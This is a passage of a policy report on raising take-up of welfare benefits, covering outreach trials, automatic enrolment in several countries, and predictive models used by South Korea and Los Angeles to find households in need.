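| Text announcing a call from an adviser, compared with a text giving a hotline number | 58,002 | 0.76% | 0.87% | $1,057 |

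The rows are not directly comparable. The text-message figures cover state tax returns filed by any route, while the others cover only returns submitted through a simplified website and so miss anyone who filed elsewhere. In the first two experiments, the researchers compared households that had received a message with households that would receive theirs later, and counted the returns submitted in a single week. Some of the extra returns may therefore have come from people who would have filed before the deadline anyway. That is less likely for the emails, which went out shortly before the deadline.

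An email cost 0.3 cents and increased filing by 1.94 percentage points, so each additional return cost about 15 cents ($0.003 ÷ 0.0194). But almost 98% of the households that received an email did not file through the website that week. The $4 cost for text messages seems to include only one two-cent message per household. Each household got two, so the true cost may be nearer $8, which is still low.

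The calls did much worse. When people had to text back "yes" to get a call, only 72 did so. When households would get a call unless they opted out, staff had time to phone only about half of them, and spoke to someone in 8.8% of those they phoned. Announcing a call raised filing by 0.11 percentage points compared with sending the hotline number, which could easily be chance. The experiment shows that this way of calling people was a poor use of money, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a conversation, because more than nine in ten calls did not lead to one. Its cost figures are also less certain than the others, because every household got some kind of text.

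Linos and colleagues also tested whether it was worth targeting the texts more precisely. Households that had not filed before should have benefited most, since the others were due to receive the money automatically. The texts raised filing by 0.75 percentage points among previous non-filers and 0.40 points among previous filers. The researchers concluded that finer targeting may not be worth paying for, but the margin of error was larger than the difference between the two groups, so the experiment could not rule out a substantial advantage for targeting. A better reason not to target more finely is that texts cost only two cents each, so an agency has little to gain by shortening the list, especially when everyone on it is already known to be poor.

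### Meetings with an adviser in France

In 2017, Castell and colleagues ran their trial of meetings with social workers with 54,418 French job seekers who received little or no unemployment benefit. Social services invited half of them to a one-hour meeting, in person or by phone, that covered 15 benefits. About 21% of those invited attended. The call centre stopped arranging meetings in each area once that area's quota was full, so attendance might have been higher with more advisers.

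Over the next six months, 28.4% of the job seekers who were invited to a meeting started to receive a new benefit, compared with 26.7% of those who were not, a difference of 1.74 percentage points. If the invitation worked only through the meeting, the whole difference came from the 21.3% who attended, and the effect on them was 1.74 ÷ 0.213, or about 8.2 points. The researchers estimate that 28.6% of these people would have taken up a benefit without the meeting, so attending made them 29% more likely to do so. The 29% is from the version published in November 2025, and the figure in the earlier draft was 31%.

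An effect of 8.2 points means that advisers held about 12 one-hour meetings for each additional claimant. If an hour of an adviser's time costs €40, those meetings cost roughly €490. The researchers estimated that additional claimants received about €67 a month, so their benefits would exceed the cost of the meetings after about eight months. Some of the new benefits did not last that long, because they went to people moving between unemployment and work.

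A year earlier, the team had tested the online simulator with 40,000 job seekers. It cost far less per person to run. Of the 20,000 people who received an email about it, 18% completed a simulation straight away. Eight months later, 49.7% of those emailed were receiving some benefit, compared with 49.4% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

The difference between the effects of the meetings and the simulator is smaller than it appears, because the researchers measured the simulator's effect by whether people were receiving any benefit, and the meetings' effect by whether they had started a new one. On the simulator's measure, the invitation to a meeting added 0.7 percentage points and the email added 0.3, and the researchers cannot rule out that the two effects were the same.

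Home visits have also led to new awards in Britain. In the trial *Does domiciliary welfare rights advice improve health-related quality of life*, 84 of the 381 disadvantaged people aged 60 and over who were offered a visit from a welfare rights adviser (22%) got an additional benefit. Some might have claimed without a visit, so the effect of the advice may be smaller. Half of the participants waited at least 58 days for the adviser's first visit.

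### Why the results differ

In the formula that Castell's team uses, a letter can correct a wrong guess about the payment, while an adviser makes applying easier. A letter should therefore work best when applying is already easy, as it was for Californians who had filed a tax return and only had to sign a worksheet. People who had not filed had to complete a whole tax return, and messages about the EITC had no effect on them. Messages about pandemic payments had some effect on similar households, but they mostly directed people to a much shorter form, and the payments were larger.

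Help should matter most when forms are hard, and the French meetings raised take-up more for benefits with longer application forms. About half of the people who attended discussed health benefits, but the meetings had no detectable effect on take-up of these, because another agency ran them and the advisers could not start the application.

Certainty about eligibility also helps, but may not be enough. The IRS had the tax returns of the people it wrote to, so it could be almost sure they qualified. Pennsylvania could not be sure from Medicaid records who qualified, and it rejected about 22% of applications in all three groups. In France, most of the job seekers who completed the simulation learned that they were probably eligible for something, yet the email about the simulation had no clear effect on take-up.

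Phone calls have worked better for health insurance than in the California tax credit experiments. *Effect of Personalized Outreach on Medicaid to Marketplace Coverage Transitions* describes a trial with 2,173 Californian households that were losing Medicaid and could buy subsidised insurance instead. Emails alone had no effect, but personal calls combined with emails raised enrolment from 14.5% to 21.4%. Public Health Post's *Call Me Maybe?* describes another experiment, in which callers offered help with renewing Medicaid. Among people who took the call and accepted help, the share who lost their insurance over incomplete paperwork was 21 percentage points lower. About 61% of those calls got through, against 8.8% in the tax experiment. People who are about to lose their health insurance also have a more urgent reason to talk than people who have never claimed a tax credit.

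Guido, Maier and Martin (2026) argue in *Leveraging health care settings to strengthen trust in light-touch benefit outreach* that messages can fail when people do not know or trust the sender, and that this may be worst for people who face language barriers. This is plausible, but none of the California experiments compared senders.

Some null results may only reflect small samples. *Effectiveness of Text Message Outreach to Promote Enrollment* (Melnick, Acciai and colleagues, 2025) found that texts did not raise enrolment in a food programme for mothers and young children among 916 Arizona households. A trial of that size would almost certainly miss the gain of half a percentage point that texts achieved in California.

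Small gains in enrolment can still be worth paying for, but the cost per additional claimant is higher. In *Effectiveness of Behaviorally Informed Letters on Health Insurance Marketplace Enrollment*, letters cost 55 cents each and $191 per additional enrolment, which implies that they raised enrolment by only about 0.3 percentage points. Pennsylvania's letters cost almost twice as much to send, but a tenth as much per additional enrolment.

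### Who responds first

The people who responded in Pennsylvania were less needy than those who enrolled without any contact. The average monthly SNAP payment, which is lower for people with more income, was $146 in the group without contact and $115 in the group that got only information. Of every 11 people who enrolled after a letter, about six would have done so anyway. If those six received $146 each, the other five averaged (11 × $115 − 6 × $146) ÷ 5, or about $78. The same calculation for the group offered help gives almost the same figure. The additional enrolees also had fewer chronic illnesses, and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language.

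The letters took nothing from needier people, who enrolled at the same rate as before. The formula predicts that the additional claimants will be less needy, because people entitled to large payments are more likely to have applied already, and a small push persuades those for whom claiming was barely worth the trouble. In France, too, the additional claimants received about €91 a month less than the other new claimants, although the margin of error is wide enough to include no difference.

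The 70% of people in Pennsylvania who did not call had more chronic illnesses than the callers, used more health care and would probably have received larger payments. Fewer than 1% of the letters came back as undeliverable, so most of these people probably got one. Castell and colleagues estimate that the meetings would have raised take-up of income benefits by 19 percentage points among job seekers who did not attend, compared with 7 among those who did. However, the 7 comes from a simpler method, and the model that produces the 19 gives about 13 for those who attended. The estimate for absent job seekers is also an extrapolation, since nobody observed them at a meeting.

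Finkelstein and Notowidigdo argue that whether outreach is worthwhile depends on why the people who respond had not claimed, as well as on their income. A letter does little for someone who correctly judged that $16 a month was not worth the paperwork, but a lot for someone who wrongly thought they would get nothing. The researchers found signs that people underestimate what they could get, and that needier people underestimate it more. They calculate that the same number of enrolments would have done considerably more good if more had come from needier people.

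Targeting does not always get worse. Bhargava and Manoli found that, among parents, simpler letters helped those with the lowest earnings most. In a much larger trial, Hemmeter and colleagues mailed 4,016,461 people aged 65 and over about Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment for older and disabled people with little money. Take-up rose substantially in relative terms, but at most 7% applied within two years. The letters that drew more applications also drew slightly weaker ones, which were less likely to lead to an award and led to smaller payments.

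Mass publicity may reach people whom letters do not. *Raising Take-up of Welfare Programs* (Leroy, 2024) studied a 2019 French reform that made a benefit for low-paid workers more generous and attracted heavy media coverage. Take-up rose by 18% in a month, an increase of almost half a million families, and the new claimants tended to be poorer and to have had no previous contact with the welfare administration. This was not a randomised trial, and the higher payments alone could have attracted people. But take-up rose by the same amount among families whose payments barely changed, which suggests that publicity was the main cause.

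### From a trial to a routine service

A trial can show how a letter affects people on an agency's list, but not what would reach people missing from it. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo estimate that only about 20% of Americans over 60 who look eligible for SNAP but do not receive it are on Medicaid. Pennsylvania's method of finding people through Medicaid would therefore miss most of them.

Agencies should also expect smaller effects than the best trials report. *Payment integrity in government programs*, a review of behavioural trials by the US government, notes that effects in government programmes tend to be smaller than in academic studies, partly because researchers are less likely to publish trials that find no effect. None of the trials described here tested whether a predictive model could better choose whom to help. A trial under way in Los Angeles may help to answer that question.

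These trials also cannot explain why agencies do not do more outreach, because the researchers randomised claimants, not agencies' budgets or targets. Some agencies run outreach routinely. Leroy notes that the IRS writes to more than half a million likely eligible tax filers each year, and that almost three million people in France have had an adviser meeting since 2014.

Who pays for the benefits may be one influence on the decision. In Pennsylvania, contacting, helping and processing each additional SNAP recipient cost about $240 in the first year, while the federal government paid that person roughly $940 in benefits. A state official could therefore bring money to residents for about a quarter of its value. DWP, which pays for Pension Credit itself, has no such incentive. The incentive will weaken for American states that have to share the cost of SNAP benefits from October 2027. At the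 top rate of 15%, each new recipient would cost the state about $140 more a year.

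## Studies of automatic enrolment and payment without a claim

Pennsylvania wrote to people who were probably eligible, and about four in five did not enrol even when offered an adviser's help. An agency that knows enough about such people could pay them without waiting for a reply. Few governments do this for benefits that depend on income, but several have automated part of the process.

### From a pre-filled form to payment without one

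| Method | What the person does | What the agency needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled form | Checks the figures and submits them | Recent income |
| Offer | Accepts the award | Every fact that decides eligibility |
| Automatic renewal | Nothing, if records confirm eligibility | Whether each person still qualifies |
| Payment without a claim | Nothing, unless they want to refuse | Every fact that decides eligibility, and how to pay |

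France has started with pre-filled forms. People who receive the minimum income or the Prime d'activité, a top-up for low-paid workers, have to declare their income every three months. Since March 2025, the declarations have arrived filled in with amounts that employers and other benefit agencies report, and claimants check and correct them. This should prevent mistakes that lead to overpayments and underpayments, but it doesn't find eligible people who have not claimed.

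CNAF, France's national family benefits fund, intended to check whether everyone on housing benefit was entitled to the Prime d'activité, and later to check everyone in its files for both the Prime d'activité and the minimum income. According to Adams, it aimed to have a single application form for all its benefits by 2027. The checks could identify families that receive one benefit but are missing another, but people outside CNAF's files would still have to apply.

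Birth benefits need much less information. In Estonia, an offer appears in the parents' online account within a week of the birth entering the population register. The Slovak Republic pays its childbirth allowance without the family doing anything. Vienna did something similar with an energy allowance by combining its own records with those of the employment service and the housing assistance scheme. If a household's circumstances had changed, the city sent it a password so that it could enter new details.

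### What happened when Massachusetts stopped

The strongest evidence comes from a government that ended automatic enrolment. In *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, Shepard and Wagner (2025) studied Commonwealth Care, a Massachusetts programme that subsidised health insurance for low-income adults who could not get it elsewhere. Adults below the poverty line could choose among several free plans. If the state approved their six-page application, it wrote to ask them to pick a plan by phone, by post or online. Until 2009 the state chose a plan for anyone who had not replied within 14 days. It then suspended this policy, and people who did not reply stayed uninsured.

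The researchers compared new enrolment before and after the change. To allow for other influences, such as the recession, they subtracted the change among people with incomes of one to two times the poverty line, whom the state had generally not enrolled automatically:

effect = (change below the poverty line) − (change above it)

New enrolment fell by 33%, close to the 34% of earlier enrollees who had never replied to the letter. The number of people who picked a plan themselves did not change, so hardly anyone's reason for ignoring the letter had been that the state would choose for them. When the state brought the policy back for three months in 2010, enrolment returned to roughly its old level, then dropped again when the policy ended.

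Having to answer one letter therefore kept out a third of the people who would otherwise have joined, although they had already applied and the insurance was free. Shepard and Wagner calculate that raising premiums by about $470 a year would have had a similar effect. Trials of reminders, phone calls and simpler information for comparable people raised take-up by only one to four percentage points.

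The people the state enrolled automatically were on average almost four years younger than the others, and 43% had a chronic illness, compared with 64%. Their medical care cost $228 a month, compared with $408. They were also slightly poorer and more likely to live in deprived neighbourhoods. Few seem to have had other cover, since only about 3% of the months people spent in the programme overlapped with private insurance.

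### Does hassle select the right people?

Some economists defend a degree of hassle on the ground that people who would gain little from a benefit give up, leaving more money for those who need it. The Massachusetts results partly support this, because the people who dropped out were healthier and probably valued insurance less. But they also cost less to insure. Shepard and Wagner argue that the state should look at the difference between value and cost, and they measure how closely the two move together:

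β = ρ × σC ÷ σV

Here ρ is the correlation between what covering a person is worth to society and what it costs the public, and σC and σV are how much that cost and value vary between people. β is the average rise in cost for each one-dollar rise in value. If β is above 1, hassle tends to keep out the wrong people.

Suppose covering a typical sick person is worth $300 a month and costs $250, while covering a healthy one is worth $200 and costs $130. Cost rises by $120 when value rises by $100, so β is 1.2. The gain from cover is $50 for the sick person and $70 for the healthy one. A letter that only sick people answer would screen out the people whose cover is worth more per dollar spent.

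In the main estimate, enrolling the people who had not replied gave at least as much value for money as enrolling those who had. This is less certain than the fall in enrolment, because nobody paid premiums for these plans, so the researchers had to infer the plans' value from how better-off people responded to premiums. If the state gave even modestly more weight to benefits for poor people, the best policy was to enrol everyone.

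The argument also applies to cash. Someone entitled to a small payment gains little from claiming it but also costs the government little. Pennsylvania's extra food-aid recipients, who were entitled to smaller payments, were generally better off than others, so missing them mattered less. But Shepard and Wagner point out that people entitled to small amounts of the Earned Income Tax Credit were often poorer workers without children.

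Automatic enrolment in Massachusetts still depended on an application, so it missed everyone who had never applied. It covered about 14,900 extra people at any time, equivalent to roughly a quarter of the eligible uninsured adults below the poverty line. Under a related policy for people who did have to pay premiums, the state moved those who stopped paying to a free plan where one was available. McIntyre, Shepard and Wagner, in *Can Automatic Retention Improve Health Insurance Market Outcomes?*, found that this prevented 14% of enrollees from losing their cover for non-payment each year.

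### Energy discounts in Italy and Portugal

Italy gives poor households a discount on their energy bills. From 2008 to 2020 they had to apply every year, and despite publicity campaigns only a third of those eligible received it. In 2021 the discount became automatic. The number of households receiving the low-income electricity discount rose from 805,303 to 2,487,599, according to *I bonus sociali elettrico e gas* (2022), a report by the Italian energy regulator, ARERA.

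Italian families declare their income and assets to qualify for many kinds of support. Each month the social security institute sends the energy system's central database a list of households that declared less than the limit, which in 2021 was €8,265 for most families on a scale that adjusts for household size. The database operator checks that nobody in the household already has the electricity discount, looks for an electricity contract in the name of an adult member, and confirms that the supply is for a home. It then tells the supplier how much to take off the bill. Italy's privacy regulator reviewed the plan beforehand and commented on how much data the institute would share and how to protect it.

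Automation did not reach everyone. Of the 4.3 million declarations the institute sent in 2021, about 58% led to an electricity discount. In 98% of the remaining cases, the operator found no active contract in a household member's name. Some of these families probably rented homes where the landlord paid the bill. Households with shared gas heating had a similar problem and in practice still had to claim. In 2021 the system sent about 2.7 million letters inviting people to identify their building's supply.

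Portugal made its electricity discount automatic on 1 July 2016. The earlier application system had reached only about 20% of potential recipients a year after the government widened eligibility, according to *Portaria n.º 178-B/2016* (Diário da República, 2016), the ministerial order that set out the new procedure. Martins, Antunes and colleagues (2021) report in *Tarifa Social de Energia* that the number of households with the discount rose by 283% between the second and third quarters of 2016. The share of household customers with the discount rose from less than 3% before automation to about 14% by 2018.

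Neither country had a comparison group, and other things were changing at the same time. In Portugal the number of recipients had already doubled in the six months before automation, and the law that introduced automation also reorganised the discounts. But it is hard to explain a near-quadrupling in a single quarter without automation. Osório de Barros, Leitão and Lopes (2019), in *A Tarifa Social de Energia*, an evaluation from the Portuguese economy ministry, found that the number of recipients rose most in rural areas. They infer that people there had known less about the discount.

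Energy distributors also reported that some discounts were wrongly going to restaurants, irrigation pumps and the shared areas of apartment blocks, mainly because one company's records did not reliably separate homes from other customers. The rules tested people's income, but the errors came from a field describing the building. The energy directorate said such cases were becoming rarer.

### Renewals that cut off eligible children

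Giving an energy discount to a restaurant wastes a little money, but errors in automatic renewal can be much more harmful because the person already depends on the benefit. American states must review the eligibility of people on Medicaid, and they restarted these reviews in 2023 after a pause during the pandemic. Federal rules require a state to first check data it can already get, such as wage records. If the data confirm that someone is eligible, the state must renew their cover without asking for a form.

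Many states had programmed this check to test the household instead of each person, although children often qualify at much higher incomes than adults. In Massachusetts around 2010, for instance, Medicaid accepted children in families with up to three times the poverty-line income, but parents only up to 1.33 times. If a mother and her two children live on twice the poverty line, the wage records show that the children qualify and she does not. A correct program renews the children at once, but one that needs the whole household to pass sends the family a form, and all three lose their insurance if the mother doesn't return it.

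On 30 August 2023, CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, ordered every state to look for this fault. Three weeks later it announced in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) that 30 states had reported the problem and nearly 500,000 people would get their cover back. The agency told CBS News that it did not know how many of them were children, only that it was "a significant number".

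This count leaves out states that barely used automatic renewal. *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto Renewal* (Georgetown University Center for Children and Families, 2023) gives the example of Texas, which had already ended cover for at least 500,000 children. Families there had to return paperwork even if the state's records might have shown that their children were still eligible. Having almost no automatic check may have done even more damage than a faulty one.

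In both cases states treated silence as a sign that a family no longer qualified, much as the Australian government treated it as proof of a debt. The health department's analysts had projected that 74% of the children who lost cover would still be eligible, according to Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Breaking News CMS Reveals States Are Incorrectly Processing Ex Parte Renewals* (2023). The threshold rule can show what that implies. If p is the chance that a child is eligible, w the cost of covering an ineligible child and m the harm of dropping an eligible one, renewal is the better choice when

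w ÷ m < p ÷ (1 − p) = 0.74 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 2.8

States would have done better to renew every child whose family did not reply, unless covering an ineligible child for another year was nearly three times as bad as leaving an eligible child uninsured.

### Old data, unrequested debts and refusal

Automatic payments can go wrong even when the program works, because the records can be out of date. Suppose an agency pays Ruth Carey £100 a month based on last year's earnings. In January she starts working more hours and is no longer entitled to the money, but the agency doesn't see her new earnings until October, after it has paid her £900 too much. If it asks for the money back, she is in debt for payments she never requested and had no particular reason to question. Dutch parents, by contrast, had applied for the advances that later became debts.

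Old records also cause the opposite error. If Ruth had lost her job in January, the agency would have kept treating her until October as someone who earned too much to qualify. She would need a way to report the change and apply, however good the automatic system was.

More recent records would reduce both errors. An agency can also avoid the debts by fixing the award for a set time, as Italy does by granting the discount for 12 months. When the income limit fell from €15,000 to €9,530 at the start of 2024, households that had joined under the higher limit kept the discount until their year ran out, according to ARERA's *I bonus sociali elettrico e gas* (2025). In Ruth's case the agency would lose £900 or a little more. It seems fairer for the agency to bear that cost, because it chose to pay without asking her.

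Some people may not want the benefit. The Portugal News reported that the Portuguese government would tell people that they now had the right to the discount and give them 30 days to object. This is a reasonable safeguard for a lower bill, but it would be weaker for anything that comes with obligations or costs. Massachusetts generally did not enrol people above the poverty line automatically because most would have had to pay a premium, and officials did not want to put them in debt. Among the people it did enrol automatically, 23% left within three months, compared with 15% of those who had chosen a plan. Some may not have wanted the insurance, although others had presumably found jobs that came with it.

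### South Korea's argument over applications

South Korean law requires anyone who wants a social security benefit to apply for it. In August 2025 the president, Lee Jae-myung, called this rule "very cruel" and said that people were dying because they did not apply. He suggested paying everyone and having those who did not need the money return it.

South Korea's government presented a plan to the cabinet on 12 May 2026. Parents would get the child allowance, parental benefit and a voucher for newborns once they registered a birth. For the basic pension and the disability pension, officials would treat the information the government already holds as an application and check whether the person qualifies. The plan required changes to six laws, according to Asia Business Daily's *No Need to Apply... "Lee Jaemyung-Style Proactive Welfare" Takes Care of You*. Officials could also apply on behalf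 of households in urgent need that include children or people with developmental disabilities, even without consent. If a household received too much, the official would not have to recover the excess.

*Application-Requirementism* (Lee, 2026), a paper from a government-funded research institute, reviews a dispute over whether requiring people to apply for benefits is the real problem, and recommends caution. Some researchers regard the requirement as a relic of a time when the state could not track people's income. Others, such as Nam, reply that the cruelty lies in strict means tests and low benefits. Lee examined four widely reported cases in which families in hardship had died, and found causes such as debt, illness, the burden of caring for relatives and a rule that made relatives responsible for supporting each other. Automatic payment would not have helped a family that the rules excluded.

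Lee also cites a survey of people below the poverty line who did not receive the main means-tested benefits. The most common reason for not applying, given by 19.3%, was that they expected to be refused because the criteria were so strict. Only 1.9% had not heard of the programme, and 1.3% found the process too complicated. Lee concludes that strict rules matter more than the application process. But some of those who expected a refusal may have been wrong, and an automatic check would help them. The survey did not establish who was eligible, so it cannot show how many such people there were.

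Lee's better argument is that an application makes it easier to hold the agency responsible. Applications are dated, so if Ruth applied on 1 March and heard nothing by June, she could prove that the agency was late. If the agency is supposed to find her and doesn't, she has no refusal to appeal against. Lee adds that paying first and settling later would make claimants answer for the government's mistakes. South Korean records omit some financial assets, untaxed income and people's capacity for work, and much of the income data is out of date. In 2020 the government paid emergency relief to everyone partly because it could not reliably identify those in need.

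Keeping the right to apply but no longer requiring an application would answer much of this objection. Canada's old-age pension already works this way. Asia Business Daily's *Rep. So Byung-hoon Proposes Three Bills to Eliminate Social Security Blind Spots* (2026) describes bills, announced by the lawmaker in April 2026, that would also allow the government to pay without an application.

### Which benefits can do without a claim

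Lee proposes automating universal benefits first and means-tested cash last. The evidence from other countries mostly supports that order. Governments already record births and dates of birth, these facts rarely change, and almost everyone concerned is eligible. Age alone may not establish eligibility, though. Canada's pension also requires years of residence, which government records do not always show. Adams reports take-up of 96.8% for the Canadian pension and 92.2% for its income-tested supplement, but the second figure covers only people who file tax returns.

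A benefit is also easier to automate if people qualify for it by receiving another one, because officials have already done the checking. New Zealand pays a winter energy supplement to people who already receive certain benefits and pensions. One of So's bills would similarly pay the disability pension automatically to people on two of the main means-tested benefits.

Disability benefits are hard to automate when the amount depends on details that only an examination can supply. Italy gives a separate electricity discount to people who rely on medical equipment at home. To set the amount, officials need a health authority's certificate stating which devices the person uses and for how many hours a day. ARERA says the process cannot be automated. About 77,000 people received this discount in 2024.

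Payroll records could give DWP Ruth's wage, but would not show whether a partner had moved in or how much she had in the bank. Italy instead asks families to declare their household and assets once, and uses the declaration for several kinds of support. By 2026 families could start from a pre-filled declaration, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Filing one form is a large improvement on filing many, but a family that never files it gets no discount.

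Even a well-designed system needs a way to correct mistakes. Italy's regulator changed its rules in late 2023 to let the database operator reconsider refusals that were not the customer's fault. In 2024 it approved new letters telling people what had blocked their discount, so they could fix the problem.

### The cost of reaching everyone

Massachusetts suspended automatic enrolment because the policy was increasing enrolment, and officials wanted to spend less on subsidies. The recession had caused a budget shortfall, and the programme had already raised premiums and charges. The suspension reduced enrolment enough to bring the programme under budget, so it could restore the policy for three months. The programme cancelled automatic enrolment permanently in 2011 as the pressure on its budget continued.

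Non-take-up is a hidden saving for the government. If a parliament promises €300 a year to three million households and a third of them claim, the benefit costs €300 million. Automatic payment would raise the cost to €900 million. To keep it at €300 million, parliament would have to cut the payment to €100, and the million households that already claimed would lose €200 each. Some of them are probably among the poorest. This is a stronger objection to automatic payment than the argument that paperwork helps direct money to the neediest people.

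This is an argument about how much to spend, however, and a legislature can settle it by changing the payment or the income limit. If it relies on forms to hold down the cost, who goes without depends on chance, on people's knowledge of the system and on whether letters arrive. Automatic enrolment can also be a cheap way to extend cover. Shepard and Wagner estimate that an extra $1 million would insure 55% to 66% more people through automatic enrolment than through larger subsidies, because much of a larger subsidy goes to people who would have enrolled anyway.

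The source of funding may help explain why Italy and Portugal went further than most. Italy funds the ordinary discounts, which cost €964 million in 2024, through a levy on other customers' bills. Portugal initially charged electricity producers about €75 million a year, though Osório de Barros and colleagues could not rule out that the companies passed the cost on. Finance ministries in both countries could therefore accept a jump in take-up without paying most of the cost themselves, whereas Massachusetts was paying for its enrollees out of a shrinking budget.

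ARERA has repeatedly argued that the state should pay for the discounts, as it does for other social policies. By April 2024 Portugal's consumers were covering the cost, and the consumer group DECO wanted the state to pay instead, according to Poupança no Minuto's *DECO advocates for the social energy tariff discount to be paid* (2024). State funding would be fairer to households that earn slightly too much to qualify and now help to pay for those that do. It would also make the discounts compete for money every year, which is what ended automatic enrolment in Massachusetts.

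## Prediction used to find people in need: South Korea, Los Angeles and France

An agency may know too little about people to pay them without a claim, but enough to guess who is in need. South Korea and Los Angeles County use such guesses to decide whom their staff should phone or visit. France's family benefits fund, CNAF, uses its model to decide whom to inspect, and its search for people who are missing out on benefits is much smaller.

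### How South Korea picks households

In February 2014 a mother and her two daughters, who were in financial crisis and getting no help, took their own lives in Songpa, a district of Seoul. The government decided it could not rely on people in such trouble to apply for help, and since December 2015 it has run a system to look for them. Kim Eun Ha, who heads a research centre at the state agency for welfare information, explains how it works in *The Current Status and Implications of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025).

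The system collects signs of hardship, such as electricity and water cut-offs, unpaid health insurance premiums and high medical bills. It began with 16 kinds of data and now uses 47, from 21 institutions, according to Park (2026), in *Number of People Identified and Supported in Welfare Blind Spots Increases 44-Fold*. Each round starts with about 11 million records. Removing duplicates, people who have died and people with no known address leaves about 9.5 million people, nearly a fifth of the population. The system then adds information about the other members of each household and uses separate machine learning models for people living alone and for larger households to pick out about 150,000 people at high risk.

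Local governments receive the names. Each neighbourhood has a visiting health and welfare team, whose members phone or visit the household, ask how it is managing and help with applications. They then enter the result in the system, and the developers use it to refine the model.

If the label in this feedback is whether an official arranged support, it depends on the official and the district as well as on the household. Someone who was at work each time the team called would count as needing nothing, and so might someone in real hardship in a district with no food bank. A model trained on these labels could learn to pass over people like them. In 2025 the support rate was 94.8% in the city of Sejong and 63.9% nationally, and need alone seems unlikely to explain the gap.

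### What counts as support

The health and welfare ministry measures the system by the share of identified people who receive support, which rose from 16.0% in 2015 to 63.9% in 2025. The table divides the support by provider, using ministry figures from Kim and Park.

| | 2015 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People identified | 114,609 | 1,388,689 | 1.37 million |
| Received public benefits or services | 13,996 (12%) | 131,873 (9%) | 298,000 (22%) |
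| Received private help | 4,322 (4%) | 554,566 (40%) | 579,000 (42%) |
| Received no support | 84% | 51% | 36% |

Private help includes food banks, charity grants and sponsorship by local organisations. Until 2023, this help accounted for the whole rise in the support rate, while the share of people receiving any public support fell. In both 2015 and 2023, 1.7% of the people identified received basic livelihood security, the main means-tested benefit. A food parcel can matter a great deal to a family without food, but it raises the support rate as much as a monthly income does.

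The public share then more than doubled in two years. Staff may have found more people who qualified, or the ministry may have changed what it counts.

The low figures for basic livelihood security don't necessarily mean the model flagged the wrong people. Kim points out that officials often find households in real difficulty whose income or assets are slightly too high for public help. Better-off districts can then turn to charities, but many other districts have little to offer. In 2022 the government said it would gradually raise the income limit for the living allowance to 35% of median income, as Kim Young-won reported in *No More "Se Monyeo Incident"*. A higher limit would help these households more than any improvement in the ranking.

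### Caseloads, privacy and people nobody can find

In 2022 each official on a visiting team had an average of 95.3 people to investigate, down from 113.4 in 2021 but well above the 66.3 of 2019, according to Asia Economy's *Field Officials Overburdened in 'Crisis Household Detection' to Prevent Welfare Blind Spots*. On Jeju the average was 218.1. One official in Seoul reported having to investigate 100 households within a month or two, on top of other duties.

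Many of the people on the lists are day labourers who are out during working hours. Others live in subdivided houses where the address has no flat number. Officials can leave a notice on the door, but many people do not want their neighbours to know that the welfare office is looking for them. The data are also about two months old when they arrive, so a family may have moved or borrowed money by then.

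Kim reports repeated complaints from people who ask the official at the door how the government knew they were in trouble, and thinks these complaints could reduce trust in the service. The government has legal authority to use the data without asking each person. But for every name it sends to a local team, it analyses the records of more than 60 people who will not hear from anyone. Most would probably object less to this than to a fraud check on the same scale, although a list of people who are ill, in debt and living alone would be very damaging if it leaked.

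By April 2026 the cases of about 3,000 identified people were still unresolved, some because officials could not find them, and the ministry planned home visits in June. Local offices have also closed cases without finding the person. In *Jeon Nam-do Councilor Choi Seon-guk Points Out 'Inadequate Management'*, Lee Jun-kyung reported the councillor's complaint that South Jeolla province was classing more and more people as "non-targets" because a home was empty or the person had moved or lost contact. A home can be empty because the family is doing better elsewhere or because it has lost the home.

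### Deaths the system missed

Several families have died in poverty since the system began, and the government has usually responded by widening the search. It added more people to the search after a mother and daughter died in Jeungpyeong in 2018, and made local surveys compulsory after a mother and son who had fled North Korea died in 2019.

In 2020 a 60-year-old woman with a disabled son lay dead at home in Seoul's Bangbae-dong for more than half a year. Yoo reported in *Six Years After the Songpa Three Mothers Incident... Welfare Blind Spots Remain* that the ministry had not been passing on the names of people who already received basic livelihood security, apparently because someone assumed they were safe.

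Another mother and two daughters died in Suwon in August 2022. According to Choi, the system had not identified them as targets. The ministry then added data on serious illness and debt, arranged to get phone numbers from telecoms companies so that staff could trace missing people, and planned to score households instead of individuals. Its example was a father with cancer who lived in a single room and whose son had fallen behind on loans and insurance premiums. Neither made the list when scored separately, but they would if they were scored together with the new data.

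These changes are sensible, but each one corrects the last known failure, and a few deaths reported in newspapers don't show how many people the system misses. The support rate doesn't either, because it covers only people the model flagged. The ministry could estimate the number by sending teams to a random sample of people with low scores, as DWP does for Universal Credit advances, but this would add visits for teams that already have more than 95 cases each.

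Asia Economy reported in July 2024 that the state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, had criticised the ministry for launching its wider new welfare information system in September 2022, when it was only 60% ready. The board does not appear to have audited the detection model itself. In 2022 it did test another government model, which recommends vacancies to jobseekers. Jobseekers applied for 12.3% of the vacancies they viewed on that model's recommendation, compared with 15.8% for the older system it was meant to improve on. A similar test of the detection model would be useful, for instance against a simple rule such as visiting everyone with three or more unpaid bills.

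### Los Angeles: a short list and a large grant

Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit searches for people who still have a home but may soon lose it. Its data come from 11 county agencies and cover health care, benefits, arrests, probation and homelessness services. Researchers at the California Policy Lab, part of the University of California, use an anonymised copy to predict who will become homeless. County staff then contact people chosen at random from a list of those at high risk.

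People who enrol get a caseworker for four to six months and an average of $6,469 for expenses that threaten their housing, such as rent arrears, a car repair or a debt. *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) puts the total cost at a little over $12,000 per household. The unit serves about 700 people a year, and each caseworker has about 15 clients at a time.

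The model is useful but misses most of the people it is looking for. On 2019 data, people on the list became homeless at nearly 3.5 times the rate of everyone eligible, according to California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit*. Yet about 62% of the people who became homeless were not on it. The two figures fit together because

share found = share listed × how much riskier the listed people are

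If the list included 38% of them, it must have included about 11% of eligible people (0.38 ÷ 3.5). A longer list would include more of them, but they would make up a smaller share of it, and the unit cannot help everyone on the current list.

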